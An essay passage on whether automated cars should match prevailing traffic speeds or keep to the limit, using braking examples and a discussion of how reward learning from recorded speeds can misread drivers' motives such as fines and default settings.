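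Differences in speed create conflicts. Suppose traffic on a road with two lanes in each direction flows at 60 km/h, with a car every 50 metres in the right-hand lane, and one car in that lane keeps to the limit of 50 km/h. Every 18 seconds, another driver catches up with it and has to brake or change lanes. If the slower car has misread the limit, as Tesla says can happen, it creates this risk without obeying the law.

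Matching the speed of traffic also makes a car easier to predict. People judge gaps partly by the speeds they are used to, and an unusually slow car may provoke impatient overtaking. These are good reasons for some flexibility about the speed limit on a fast road where everyone else is speeding.

They are much weaker in a 30 km/h zone, where the limit mainly protects people outside the cars. The Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* says the benefits of its general 30 km/h limit include shorter braking distances, less severe accidents, less noise and easier sharing of the road.

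Suppose a child steps into the road 12.7 metres ahead, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, the car stops just in time. From 44 km/h, it has barely started to brake when it hits the child at about 43 km/h. Driving at 44 km/h instead of 30 saves 38 seconds per kilometre. Nearly every trip ends without a collision, so the driver experiences the time saved every day but may never have a collision.

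Cars that match the speed of traffic also affect that speed. A few cars that keep to the limit may hold up others, but many could slow traffic on the whole road. Cars that match the median would help preserve the speed people already drive at. Because speeding is very common in Finland, Traficom assumed that speeding with the system could be very common too.

### What a speeding driver wants

Recordings do not show why people exceed the limit, and the possible reasons have different implications for an automated car.

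| Why the driver speeds | What would probably slow them down | Should the car do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Values the time saved | More time for the trip | Only if the time is worth the risk to others |
| Follows an informal norm | Slower traffic around them | Perhaps, where a difference in speed is dangerous |
| Does not expect a fine | A speed camera | No, the lack of a camera does not make the road safer |
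| Drives at that speed out of habit | A reminder or a new road layout | No |
| Has not noticed the limit | A clearer sign | No |

Several of these reasons may apply to the same driver, and a reward function fitted only to speeds will combine them. Suppose 88% of drivers speed on a street. Under the noisily rational formula with β = 1, their reward for speeding appears to be 2 higher than their reward for keeping to the limit. If a new camera lowers the reward for speeding by 3, the share who speed falls to 27%. A learner that leaves out enforcement will infer that drivers have come to care more about safety, although they only want to avoid a fine.

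A learner with information about the camera can distinguish between these explanations, but that does not settle how the car should drive. If people speed because they do not expect a fine, that explains their behaviour but does not justify it.

People's behaviour can also differ from what they endorse. Someone may drive at 44 km/h through other people's streets but support a 30 km/h limit on their own street. In the ratings research, students on average preferred to be driven more cautiously than they drove themselves. A resident or cyclist might want the car to be even more cautious than a passenger would.

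The law is one imperfect record of what a society endorses, since authorities sometimes set a speed limit badly or fail to update it. But they give some weight to people outside the car when they set limits, whereas recorded speeds mostly reflect drivers' choices.

Tesla's own changes could mislead a learner in the same way as a new camera. Suppose a driver set the offset to 10% in the spring and never changed it. To the learner, every trip since then looks like a new decision to speed. Once Tesla makes the offset return to zero at each start, the same driver may not bother to set it again, and a learner that does not know about the new default will infer that the driver now cares more about the limit.
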